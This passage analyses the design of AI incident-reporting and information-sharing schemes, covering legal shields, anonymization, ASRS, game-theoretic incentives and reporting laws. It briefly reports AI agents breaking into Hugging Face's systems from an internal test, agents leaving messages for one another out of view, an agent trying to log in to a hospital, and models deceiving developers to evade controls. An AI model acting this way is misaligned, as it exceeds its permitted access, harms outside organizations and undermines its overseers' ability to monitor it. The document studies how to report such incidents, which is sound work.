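Another objection to legal shields is that they weaken accountability. If a company can report its failures in confidence, and regulators can't use the reports, it may feel less pressure to prevent the next failure. People who were harmed may never learn why. This objection is weaker against CISA 2015, because the act protects the sharing of information but leaves the company answerable for the incident. When Congress debated the act, the main concerns were privacy and the government's use of the information. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act.

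The objection is stronger against extending the act to AI accidents. In an ordinary cyberattack, the company that sends the report is usually a victim. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the company may have caused the harm, and the injured person has no access to its logs. A broad shield could hide the evidence that person needs. Congress could instead protect only the report from being used against Alder in court. Alder would have to keep the original logs, which would remain open to discovery.

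SAFE avoids this objection because its draft doesn't change anyone's legal rights. The hospital could still sue Alder over the Alder agent's attempt to log in. But the hospital's lawyers might also demand Alder's confidential report to SAFE, and a private exchange can't promise to defy a court order. Alder's lawyers would therefore have a reason to keep the report very short, even if SAFE's analysts could learn more from a longer one.

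## Anonymization: hiding who had the incident

Alder's lawyers would worry less about who reads the report if readers couldn't tell it was about Alder. Anonymity hides whom a report is about or who sent it. It is separate from confidentiality, which limits who may see the report. For example, FS-ISAC could send its members a restricted warning that names Alder, or somebody could post an unsigned warning on a public website.

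### What the exchanges promise to hide

An exchange can hide the person who sent a report, the organization that had the incident, or the people whose data appears in the logs. It can also keep the reports private and publish only totals. Suppose an engineer at Alder reports that managers ignored a warning. Removing Alder's name protects the company, but the managers will still recognize the incident and may guess who reported it. Hiding both names does not protect a claimant whose medical records are in the attached log.

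*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes open, confidential and anonymous reporting. In an anonymous system, only the reporters know who they are. By that standard MITRE's initiative is confidential, because MITRE would need to know an organization's identity to consider it for membership. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for an AI incident hub that would work similarly, letting contributors reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone.

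| To hide | MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | ISACs | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender | From recipients, but not from MITRE | Each ISAC sets its own rules | Reports are confidential |
| The affected organization | Yes | Each ISAC sets its own rules | A design principle, not yet implemented |
| People in the logs | Probably, since MITRE sanitizes the data | Personal data unrelated to the threat, if members share under CISA 2015 | Presumably under the same principle |
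| Everything except totals | MITRE can combine records to show trends | No common promise | No, since SAFE would also publish lessons |

The entry on SAFE's design principle comes from TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026). SAFE's anonymity might be short-lived, because a member that publishes its own report would presumably be named in it.

For MITRE's initiative, Colter and colleagues give no test for deciding when a record is anonymous enough.

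### Counting the organizations that fit

One such test is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others, so nobody can use those details to narrow a record down to fewer than *k* subjects. The equivalent for a single incident report is to count the organizations that fit everything in it. Region, size, date and product each shrink that count, even though they don't name anyone.

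The numbers in this example are invented. In a country with 4,000 hospitals, one hospital's AI scheduling assistant emails patients' records to the wrong people. A tenth of the hospitals are in the same region, and one in 20 of those uses the same assistant. In a second incident, a coding agent deletes a customer's files. Eight developers make models advanced enough to run such an agent, five of them sell one, and only one released a new version that week.

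| What the report includes | Hospital incident | Frontier-model incident |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of organization | 4,000 hospitals | 8 developers |
| One more detail | Region: 400 | Product type: 5 |
| Two more details | Region and product: 20 | Product type and date of release: 1 |

The hospital is still one of 20, but anybody who follows AI news can name the developer.

Even *k* = 20 may protect the hospital less than it seems. If one company owns all 20 hospitals, readers can tell which company had the incident. If a local newspaper has mentioned email trouble at one of them, readers will suspect that one first. A second exchange might publish its own version of the report that leaves out the region but includes the hospital's size, and a reader could combine the two to narrow the list.

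Recipients can also rule themselves out as the source. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so an anonymous report from one of them leaves each of the others with only five candidates, even if the report contains no details.

### Why AI reports are easy to trace

AI developers are hard to anonymize mainly because there are so few of them. An insurer like Alder is easier to hide, because many other insurers could have suffered the same phone fraud.

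A model's behaviour can also identify it. Models differ in the phrases they use most, the requests they refuse and the way they use tools. If a report quotes a publicly available model, a competitor could give the same task to all eight developers' models and see which one responds that way. This is harder with an unreleased model, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in.

To hide OpenAI's role in that break-in, an exchange would have had to delete the server and storage account names that revealed it. But without the storage account's name, OpenAI would have had little to search for in its own logs.

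Prompts and agent logs are the hardest material to clean. The log from Alder's claims agent might contain customers' letters, a diagnosis and a working password. It might also contain Alder's instructions for spotting fraud, which a competitor could copy and a criminal could study. Deleting names isn't enough, because other details can identify a person. If a claimant dropped a phone off a ferry during a sister's wedding, any of the guests would recognize the claim.

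Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness, the software around an agent, is like an aircraft's flight recorder, and that security experts should have access to it after an accident. Access would help them find the cause, but it would also give them a complete record of what the agent read and did, which is much harder to anonymize than a page written by an engineer.

### What each deletion costs

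An analyst at another hospital would want at least four details about the scheduling assistant. Each could help identify the hospital or its supplier.

| Detail | What it could give away | What the analyst loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier, and perhaps its few customers | Whether the analyst's own hospital has the same flaw |
| Tools | Which other products the hospital uses | How the assistant got to the records |
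| Permissions | How the hospital organizes its work | Which control was missing |
| Timeline | A match with a known outage or product release | How fast the failure happened, and which logs to search |

Often the exchange can blur a detail instead of deleting it. It could replace clock times with intervals such as "40 minutes later", which hides the date but keeps the order and speed of events. It could describe the permissions as "could email outside the hospital without approval", which is all another hospital needs to check its own settings. The model version is harder to blur, because nobody can tell from "a recent version" whether to switch the assistant off.

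Which detail the exchange deletes also matters. If one in 20 hospitals nationwide uses the assistant, removing the region while keeping the product raises *k* from 20 to 200. The analyst loses very little, since the flaw probably has nothing to do with geography. Removing the product and keeping the region would raise *k* to 400 but make the warning nearly useless. Deleting details can't hide the developer as well, because its *k* can't exceed eight whatever the exchange removes.

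### Warning the people affected

Anonymity is hardest to keep when somebody outside the company has been harmed. In July an intermediary could have told Hugging Face to cancel certain credentials without naming OpenAI, and that might have been enough for the first hour. Hugging Face would then have needed to know what the agents took, where they put it and whether they were still running, and OpenAI's staff were the best people to ask. An intermediary could carry questions back and forth, but that would slow an urgent investigation to keep the responsible company anonymous.

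Birch doesn't need OpenAI's name to check its own agents. So it makes sense to tell the victim everything relevant, including who was responsible, and to give other organizations an anonymized account. But victims can make an incident public themselves, as Hugging Face did five days before OpenAI. Customers who receive a notice about exposed data, which SAFE would require, also know which company sent it, and any of them can tell a journalist.

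Anonymity is therefore more realistic for near misses and for incidents that stayed inside one company. It may also be easier to hide who had them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI is at all similar, several developers will have had almost the same near miss, and a report from one developer could describe any of them.

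### Delay, totals and computation on encrypted data

Delaying a report makes its date less revealing. If the exchange held the report on the coding agent for six months and dated it only "the first half of the year", the report might again fit all five developers that sell such agents. But other customers could lose their files in the meantime. An exchange could reduce this risk by naming the missing control at once and sending the full account later.

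Publishing only totals hides more, but somebody has to see the individual figures to add them up. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that companies often refused to disclose their losses to a third party for this purpose, because thieves might steal the data or staff might release it by accident.

Multi-party computation lets organizations calculate a total without revealing their individual figures to anyone. In a simple version, Alder, Birch and a third insurer, Elm, want to know how much AI fraud has cost them altogether. Each splits its loss into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

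| Loss | Number Alder gets | Number Birch gets | Number Elm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: 30 | 12 | 45 | −27 |
| Birch: 50 | 20 | −10 | 40 |
| Elm: 10 | −5 | 8 | 7 |
| Sum | 27 | 43 | 20 |

Each insurer announces only the sum of its own column. The three sums add up to 90, which is the total loss. Birch received the number 45 from Alder, but that reveals nothing, because Alder could have picked it whatever its loss was. (Real systems draw the numbers from a far larger range.)

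Researchers at MIT have used this kind of method on real cyber incidents, though not on AI incidents. Their platform, SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*, each company then uses its own secret key to help unlock only the answer. Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) reports that the first test covered six large firms. The test assessed how widely the firms had adopted 171 security measures and looked for links between adoption and the losses from 49 incidents. One area the team chose for further study was keeping an inventory of hardware so that only authorized devices get access.

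A result like that can help a company plan next year's budget but won't stop an attack this week. The participants also have to agree on questions and categories in advance, which is difficult when they don't yet agree on what an AI incident is. Nobody can easily check whether a company left out its worst incident. Encryption also doesn't limit what people can work out from the answer. Alder can subtract its own 30 from the total of 90 and learn that Birch and Elm lost 60 between them. If only Alder and Birch had taken part, Alder would know Birch's exact loss.

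### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example for SAFE to learn from. ASRS relies on a trusted intermediary that soon removes the sender's identity from each report.

NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents grew out of a crash on December 1, 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, agreed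 to fund a reporting system and asked NASA to run it because NASA has no power to punish airlines or pilots. The system opened in April 1976.

Gabriel Accascina, who criticized SAFE for lacking a public institution, once filed a report after flying through a corner of restricted airspace. He explains in CircleID that another radio call drowned out part of the controller's message, so an instruction to remain clear sounded like permission to enter. Other pilots could learn from the incident without knowing who had been flying.

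NASA removes a reporter's identity in two steps. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which an analyst can use to ask the reporter questions. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it and keeps no copy, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Analysts also delete anything in the report itself that could identify the reporter or any person or company it names.

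The returned strip is the reporter's proof of having filed, which can matter if the FAA later investigates. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
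- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it

The FAA can't use the report for enforcement, but it can act on evidence from elsewhere. Some people file for reasons other than the waiver. AOPA, a pilots' association, says about 42 percent of reports don't involve broken rules.

ASRS excludes accidents and crimes. If somebody reports one anyway, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. The Linux Foundation is therefore wrong to describe ASRS as designed to "analyze and respond to flight accidents". Most of what SAFE would require companies to report, such as breaking into another company's system, looks more like the events ASRS excludes, so ASRS is a better parallel for SAFE's near misses.

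ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimates that it will receive about 126,000 reports in 2025 and spend roughly $3 million processing them. Airlines forward 85% of them from their own reporting programs, so the employer has usually received the report before NASA removes the name. The FAA states that nobody's confidentiality has been breached under NASA's management.

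### What AI reporting lacks

ASRS reports come from individuals. Airline and air taxi pilots sent in 4,695 reports in February 2026 alone. Under SAFE, the reporter would usually be a company, and a frontier developer would be one of only a few.

AI also has no equivalent of NASA. TinyFish points out that reports to SAFE would go to the alliance itself, and many of its members sell AI products. NASA doesn't let ASRS analysts hold continuing jobs with airlines or the FAA, but it can hire retired pilots, controllers and mechanics. Advanced AI is too new to have many retired experts, so an exchange with the same rule would struggle to find staff. SAFE also doesn't offer anything like the FAA's waiver, which a private alliance has no power to grant.

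Wei and Heim list further differences between aviation and AI. Competition may discourage AI developers from sharing, and they have been reluctant to disclose technical details that others would need to learn from a failure. Labour unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programs but barely exist in AI. General-purpose AI also causes harm in many industries, which makes it harder to decide who should report and to whom. NASA runs a close copy of ASRS for railroads, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads joined.

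The closest match to ASRS might be a channel for individual engineers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a de-identified channel for whistleblowers and engineers to describe failures without fear of repercussions. One of the OpenAI staff who saw agents leaving messages for one another in May could have used it. But perhaps a dozen people knew about those messages, so a detailed account would have identified the team even without names. An intermediary could wait until engineers at three developers had described similar behaviour and then publish a single account that fits all three, if such a delay were acceptable.

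## Why organizations do or do not share

A pilot who reports an honest mistake to NASA may avoid a suspension, but when Alder warns Birch about a failure of Alder's claims agent, Birch gets most of the benefit and Alder bears the burden. Soon after the first ISACs opened, economists began to study why a company would send such a warning. A small game illustrates the problem they found.

### A game with two insurers

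Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have one report a month that the other could use. Each report is worth 5 to the recipient, while the sender loses 2 in staff time, legal advice and the risk of embarrassment.

| | Birch shares | Birch withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder shares** | Each gains 3 | Alder loses 2, Birch gains 5 |
| **Alder withholds** | Alder gains 5, Birch loses 2 | Each gains 0 |

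If Birch shares, Alder gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If Birch withholds, Alder loses 2 by sharing and gets 0 by withholding. Alder therefore does better by 2 if it withholds, whatever Birch does, and Birch is in the same position. So both withhold and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had shared. Taking other members' reports without sending any is called free-riding.

The result can change if the companies expect to face the same choice every month. Suppose each company shares until the other withholds, and then never shares again. Let *d* be how much a company values next month's gains compared with this month's, so that *d* = 1 means equally and *d* = 0 means not at all. Sharing every month is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*). Withholding is worth 5 this month and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if 3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5, or *d* ≥ 2/5.

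More generally, *d* must be at least the cost of a report divided by its value. If better legal protection cut the cost from 2 to 1, the threshold would fall to 1/5. If Alder's lawyers expected a lawsuit and put the cost at 4, the threshold would rise to 4/5, and if the cost were above 5, no amount of patience would be enough.

An exchange can also exclude companies that don't contribute. Suppose it gives Birch's report to Alder only if Alder has sent one too. If Birch shares, withholding now gets Alder 0 instead of 5, so sharing is the better choice even in a single month. But if Alder expects Birch to withhold, it would lose 2 by sending a report and get nothing back. The rule removes the incentive to free-ride when others are sharing, but it may not get companies to start.

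This assumes that Alder can tell when Birch withholds something, but Birch's silence might only mean that it had nothing to report that month. If Alder needs an extra month to be sure, Birch can collect 5 twice before Alder stops sharing, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.63.

### Two models with different answers

This game takes as given a cost of 2 for sharing, which represents legal expenses and embarrassment. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed that sharing can leave firms worse off even without such costs. In its model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security, and sharing lets a fraction of one firm's spending also protect the other.

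Suppose Alder and Birch would each spend $90,000 on protection if neither shared. In the simplest version of the model, if an exchange makes both share half of what they learn, each spends $60,000 and gets $30,000 worth of protection from the other. They are as safe as before for two-thirds of the price. If Alder then stops sharing while Birch continues, Birch goes back to spending $90,000. Half of that protects Alder, so Alder needs to spend only $45,000, which is $15,000 less than when it shared.

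Alder's reports let Birch cut its own security budget, which leaves Birch with less to share. When both firms can choose how much to share, the model's only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. Forcing them to share always lowers each firm's total costs, but it doesn't always make them safer. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%.

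Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set prices. Sharing can make customers trust the whole industry more, so demand rises and the firms have less need to undercut each other. When one firm shares more, the other has a reason to do the same. The benefit is greater when the firms are larger and customers can switch between them more easily, so fierce competitors may gain the most from sharing.

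Part of the firms' gain comes from higher prices, which customers pay. The result can reverse if a firm's security costs grow with its sales, because sharing then lowers its rival's costs and lets the rival cut prices. A firm may also lose by joining an exchange if customers already think its rival's product is more secure.

The two models disagree largely over whether customers notice and reward sharing. Gal-Or and Ghose had in mind companies such as Symantec, which sell security products to large corporate customers who might well care about sharing. Alder's customers probably don't know that FS-ISAC exists, so the more pessimistic model seems to fit Alder better. Both models also assume that what a firm shares is true.

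Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms share more when one commits first and the other follows. This suggests that an empty exchange could start by recruiting a large member that publicly promises to report regardless of what the others do.

### Is the shared information worth having?

The game assumes that a report is worth 5 to Birch. Researchers have measured what commercial and shared threat feeds contain, which is easier than measuring what the feeds prevent.

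Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious file hashes, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. The feeds came from public lists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of organizations shared data. Most addresses appeared in only one feed of their kind. The share was 73% for addresses that scan networks for weaknesses, 88% for those that try to guess passwords, and over 97% for the other kinds, such as addresses that spread malware or send spam.

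This could be an argument for sharing, since it suggests that another company will usually have seen things Alder hasn't. It could also mean the feeds contain a lot of noise, and Li and colleagues found some evidence of that. Of the 47 address feeds, 33 included at least one address that no traffic could have reached at the time, and 21 included addresses belonging to popular websites.

Paying more does not clearly solve the problem. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one did so on average more than a month after the other, though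 this is a rough figure based on 44 indicators.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan, whose organizations paid for threat intelligence. All 14 valued context that helped them understand an alert, and only three mentioned price. Their scarcest resource was analysts' time. The head of security operations at an internet provider said one paid source had "a negative value" because most of its alarms were false. An analyst at a bank tended to ignore a trusted group that sent emails constantly, but would probably read a source that sent them twice a year.

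The interviews give some support for groups like ISACs. A team leader at an oil and gas company said its network of companies in the same sector quite often had information before the paid vendors. But the bank analyst said a colleague at another bank, who was busy too, would usually send only some indicators or a short note. Sharing groups may therefore provide information faster than vendors, but in a less polished form. The researchers interviewed fourteen people, found mainly through personal contacts and LinkedIn, which is too few to tell how common either experience is.

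None of these studies counted the attacks that shared information stopped. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a framework for measuring the volume, timeliness, coverage and quality of shared STIX data, but found few empirical studies of how well such data helps to mitigate attacks. The evidence that sharing is useful therefore consists of examples and defenders' own reports. A typical indicator may be almost useless, and a well-explained warning could be far more useful. This suggests that, for AI systems, a short description of a missing control would help defenders more than a feed of ten thousand hostile prompts.

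### Does a report repay the company that sends it?

For a single report, the answer is usually no, because an ordinary ISAC sends Alder the same warnings whether or not Alder contributes.

Sharing can sometimes benefit Alder itself. It might get back an analysis of malware that it posts, as in the NIST handbook's example. Gal-Or and Ghose cite research suggesting that sharing can deter attackers, presumably because a method that works on one member soon stops working on the rest. Alder may also want a reputation for helping others, which could get it a quicker answer the next time it needs help.

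The costs of sharing vary widely, so a single figure of 2 is a simplification. An analyst can post an address in a minute. For a report on Alder's claims agent, somebody would have to pick out the relevant parts of the logs, remove customers' details and get the lawyers' approval. A leak could also cost Alder a lot. In January 2003, the security company Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre. The company claimed that CERT had passed its reports of software flaws to outsiders, including potential competitors.

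Fear of lawsuits also discourages people from reporting. Wei and Heim, whose study covers incident reporting in nine US industries, cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports. Doctors' stated intentions are weak evidence of what an AI company would do, but they suggest that legal risk matters. An exchange can also lose members if it seems useless. Some railroads withdrew from the system closely modeled on NASA's aviation system because they thought it was ineffective.

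### Do members contribute as well as consume?

In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. ISACs were new then, so these figures don't show what ISAC members do today.

The best-documented later example is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the automatic feed that the agency CISA runs under CISA 2015. Participants can connect for free, receive indicators in STIX format and send their own. In a 2020 audit, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that more organizations had joined but that the indicators often lacked the context needed to act on them. In September 2024, the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022 and that participation had dropped to its lowest level since 2017.

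A large part of the decline occurred because a major federal contributor stopped sending indicators over security concerns about moving them into AIS, so free-riding doesn't explain all of it. The inspector general also criticized CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. Still, if one contributor's departure can remove so much of the total, most of the other participants must have been contributing very little. That fits the Congressional Research Service's more recent description of a feed that mainly distributes the government's own indicators.

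AIS made it easy to contribute and gave companies legal protection, but it didn't penalize companies that didn't share. In the game, this reduces the loss of 2 from sharing but doesn't change the 5 that a company can get without sharing. The outcome roughly matches the game's prediction, although the poor quality of the data could also explain why companies lost interest.

### How the sums change for AI

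Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, which should make sharing easier to sustain. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum expect to deal with one another for years, and the group could credibly threaten to exclude a member that shared nothing. In an ISAC with hundreds of members, one that shared nothing would probably go unnoticed.

AI developers' reputations depend heavily on safety, which could encourage or discourage sharing. Suppose one developer's agent deletes a hospital's records. If hospitals switch to a second developer, that developer gains from an accident it might have prevented with a warning. Gordon and colleagues left this possibility out of their model, but they noted that it would give a firm a reason to withhold information. If hospitals instead stop using AI agents altogether, both developers lose, so each has a selfish reason to help the other.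 Customers probably switch developers after small failures and abandon agents after disasters. Developers would then be most willing to share information about the gravest dangers, which is consistent with the Forum's narrow list of topics.

Information about AI also loses value quickly, so delay weakens the incentive to share it. Suppose a report on a hostile prompt is worth 5 on the first day and 2.5 after three weeks of legal review. If sharing it has a cost of 2, the delay doubles the threshold for *d* from 2/5 to 4/5. If the model's developer releases a new version in the meantime and the value drops below 2, the cost to Alder exceeds the benefit to Birch.

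Near misses should cost little to report, because there is no victim to sue and no customer to notify. If the cost of a report were only 0.5, Alder and Birch could keep sharing with *d* as low as 1/10, provided each could see when the other withheld something. But outsiders usually don't know that a near miss happened, so they can't punish a company for hiding it. An exchange therefore has to make companies want to report near misses.

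The game also assumes that the players are equals, but Alder and the developer of its model are not. The developer could warn thousands of users about a flaw, but most of them would have nothing comparable to offer in return, so a rule of strict reciprocity would exclude them. The developer still has a commercial reason to listen to these users, since their reports can help it improve the product, and to warn them, since they might otherwise leave.

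### What an exchange can do about free-riding

Each of the usual remedies changes a different number in the game.

| Remedy | Effect on Alder's choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat membership fee | None, since Alder pays it either way | Pays for analysts but not for reports |
| Discount for useful reports | Sharing wins if the discount is more than 2 | Somebody has to judge what is useful |
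| Strict reciprocity | Withholding brings 0 instead of 5 | Shuts out members that have had no incidents |
| Tiered access | Withholding brings only part of the 5 | Staff must decide what everybody gets |
| Liability relief | Lowers the cost of 2 | Some cost always remains |
| Pressure from customers or insurers | Adds a reward for sharing or a penalty for silence | They rarely know what a company withheld |

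Congress chose liability relief as the remedy, but relief alone can't solve the problem. In a game that lasts only one month, a company does better by keeping quiet if reporting has any downside at all. Relief makes sharing easier for companies that already expect to deal with each other again. This may partly explain why Michael Daniel told Roll Call he had noticed so little change in sharing.

Strict reciprocity has a loophole. Alder could submit a worthless list of old addresses every month and receive Birch's best work in return. Tiered access has the same loophole, but it treats small members better. Suppose every member gets urgent warnings worth 2, and contributors also get the full analysis, for a total of 5. If Birch shares, Alder gets 2 by withholding and a net 3 by sharing. Alder does better by sharing as long as the urgent warnings are worth less than 3, so an exchange can be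 fairly generous to members that have nothing to report. Tiered access looks like the best arrangement for an AI-ISAC whose members include both developers and small clinics.

Gordon and colleagues designed a more exact remedy. The exchange would charge each firm for the other firms' actual losses and pay it a fixed sum equal to the average losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Suppose a breach would cost Birch 100 and would have a 1 in 10 chance of happening under those conditions. Alder gets 10 in advance and pays 100 if the breach happens, so it breaks even on average. If Alder withholds information and the chance rises to 1 in 5, Alder loses 10 on average, so it has as much financial reason to prevent Birch's losses as its own.

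No exchange is likely to run this scheme, because it would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's choices affected the chance of a breach. An insurer that sold cyber cover to both Alder and Birch could come closer, because it would pay for both companies' losses. A warning that saved Birch 5 would save the insurer money too, so it could afford to give Alder a discount of more than 2. But the insurer might also raise Alder's premium after reading its report, so it would need to promise not to.

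Customers could encourage sharing by requiring it in their contracts. A hospital that buys an AI agent could require the supplier to join an exchange and pass on warnings within a day. The hospital could check this more easily than whether the supplier had reported every near miss. Gordon and colleagues warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches. If an exchange paid for each report, a member might earn money from careless tests.

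### What the law already requires

Governments can also make reporting compulsory. In the game, a fine works if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than the cost of reporting. With a fine of 40 and a 1 in 10 chance of being caught, staying silent costs 4 on average, so Alder reports. For a near miss that outsiders would discover only 1 time in 100, the average cost falls to 0.4 and Alder stays silent.

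Three laws show how governments have drawn the line:

| | CIRCIA (US) | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of critical infrastructure covered by the final rule | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property | Critical safety incidents |
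| Usual deadline | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred | 15 days after becoming aware of it | 15 days after discovering it |
| Shorter deadline | 24 hours after paying a ransom | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | The agency CISA | National market surveillance authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases |

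CIRCIA's reporting duty doesn't apply until its final rule takes effect. Nobody can obtain the required reports through discovery or use them as evidence in court, but the company's original records stay available. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only AI systems classed as high-risk, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for those systems. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

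SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, if death or injury results. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only as deception, and OpenAI could dispute whether its agents had deceived it. Other developers would need to hear about such an event quickly, but under SB 53 they can expect an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

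*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) recommends a much stronger duty for the US. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. The agency could then investigate the model and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

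This definition would include many near misses, and rivals that had never heard of the incident would learn from it through the agency's orders. But a developer could report less by making vaguer claims, so somebody would have to reject weak cases before release. The proposal also focuses on models that the public can already use. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too, and the July break-in, which began in an internal test, is a good reason to require them to.

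### Do duties make companies less candid?

Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from incidents and holding companies accountable for them. Few reporting systems do both, because the two goals call for different designs. A company has a reason not to report voluntarily to an agency that can fine it, as the Frontier Model Forum also argues.

Companies can also comply with reporting rules without sharing anything useful. Firms that fear lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records, so they have less to report. When the US road safety regulator used unclear rules to request documents about defects, some carmakers gave misleading answers or denied that a problem concerned safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. Overlapping duties also add paperwork. In 2023, the US government counted at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, across 22 agencies.

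These examples show that reporting duties can fail, but not that voluntary reporting would have done better. The carmakers had little reason to volunteer the same documents. The stronger version of the argument is that a new duty would reduce existing voluntary sharing, but Wei and Heim don't cite a case where anyone measured such a drop.

There is better evidence that voluntary schemes miss a lot. Most US railroads never joined the voluntary scheme for their industry. By one estimate, 90% of reports in the main US database of problems with drugs and medical devices come from manufacturers that have to send them. Reporting duties can also change what companies do before an incident. One study found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% after states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted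 data, even if the thieves also took the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Voluntary reporting can work very well under the right conditions. The FAA encourages but does not require reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, and a study that Wei and Heim cite in the longer version of their paper estimated that 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft were reported. Pilots are rarely to blame for hitting a bird and have little to lose by reporting it. Reports also came through at least ten systems besides the main one, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's records is much more embarrassing to report, and there may be no third party who sees it and can report it.

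Wei and Heim chose nine industries that already had well-established reporting, so their study offers less evidence about why reporting never took hold elsewhere. They also focused on safety and rights rather than on attacks against AI systems, and did not weigh the full costs of reporting against its benefits. Their examples still suggest a sensible division between mandatory and voluntary reporting. In most of these industries, organizations must report deaths, serious injuries and other severe events, which are hard to hide. Voluntary channels mostly handle near misses, where a threat of punishment would be hard to enforce and would likely discourage reports.

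For AI, that would mean a short list of severe incidents that companies must report by law, and a separate, protected channel for everything else. The list should include unauthorized access to another organization's systems, which SB 53's definition largely leaves out. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion on its own, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret, and a fine for not reporting it would have been a credible threat. Only OpenAI's staff could see the agents' messages in May, so reporting those would have required the protected channel.
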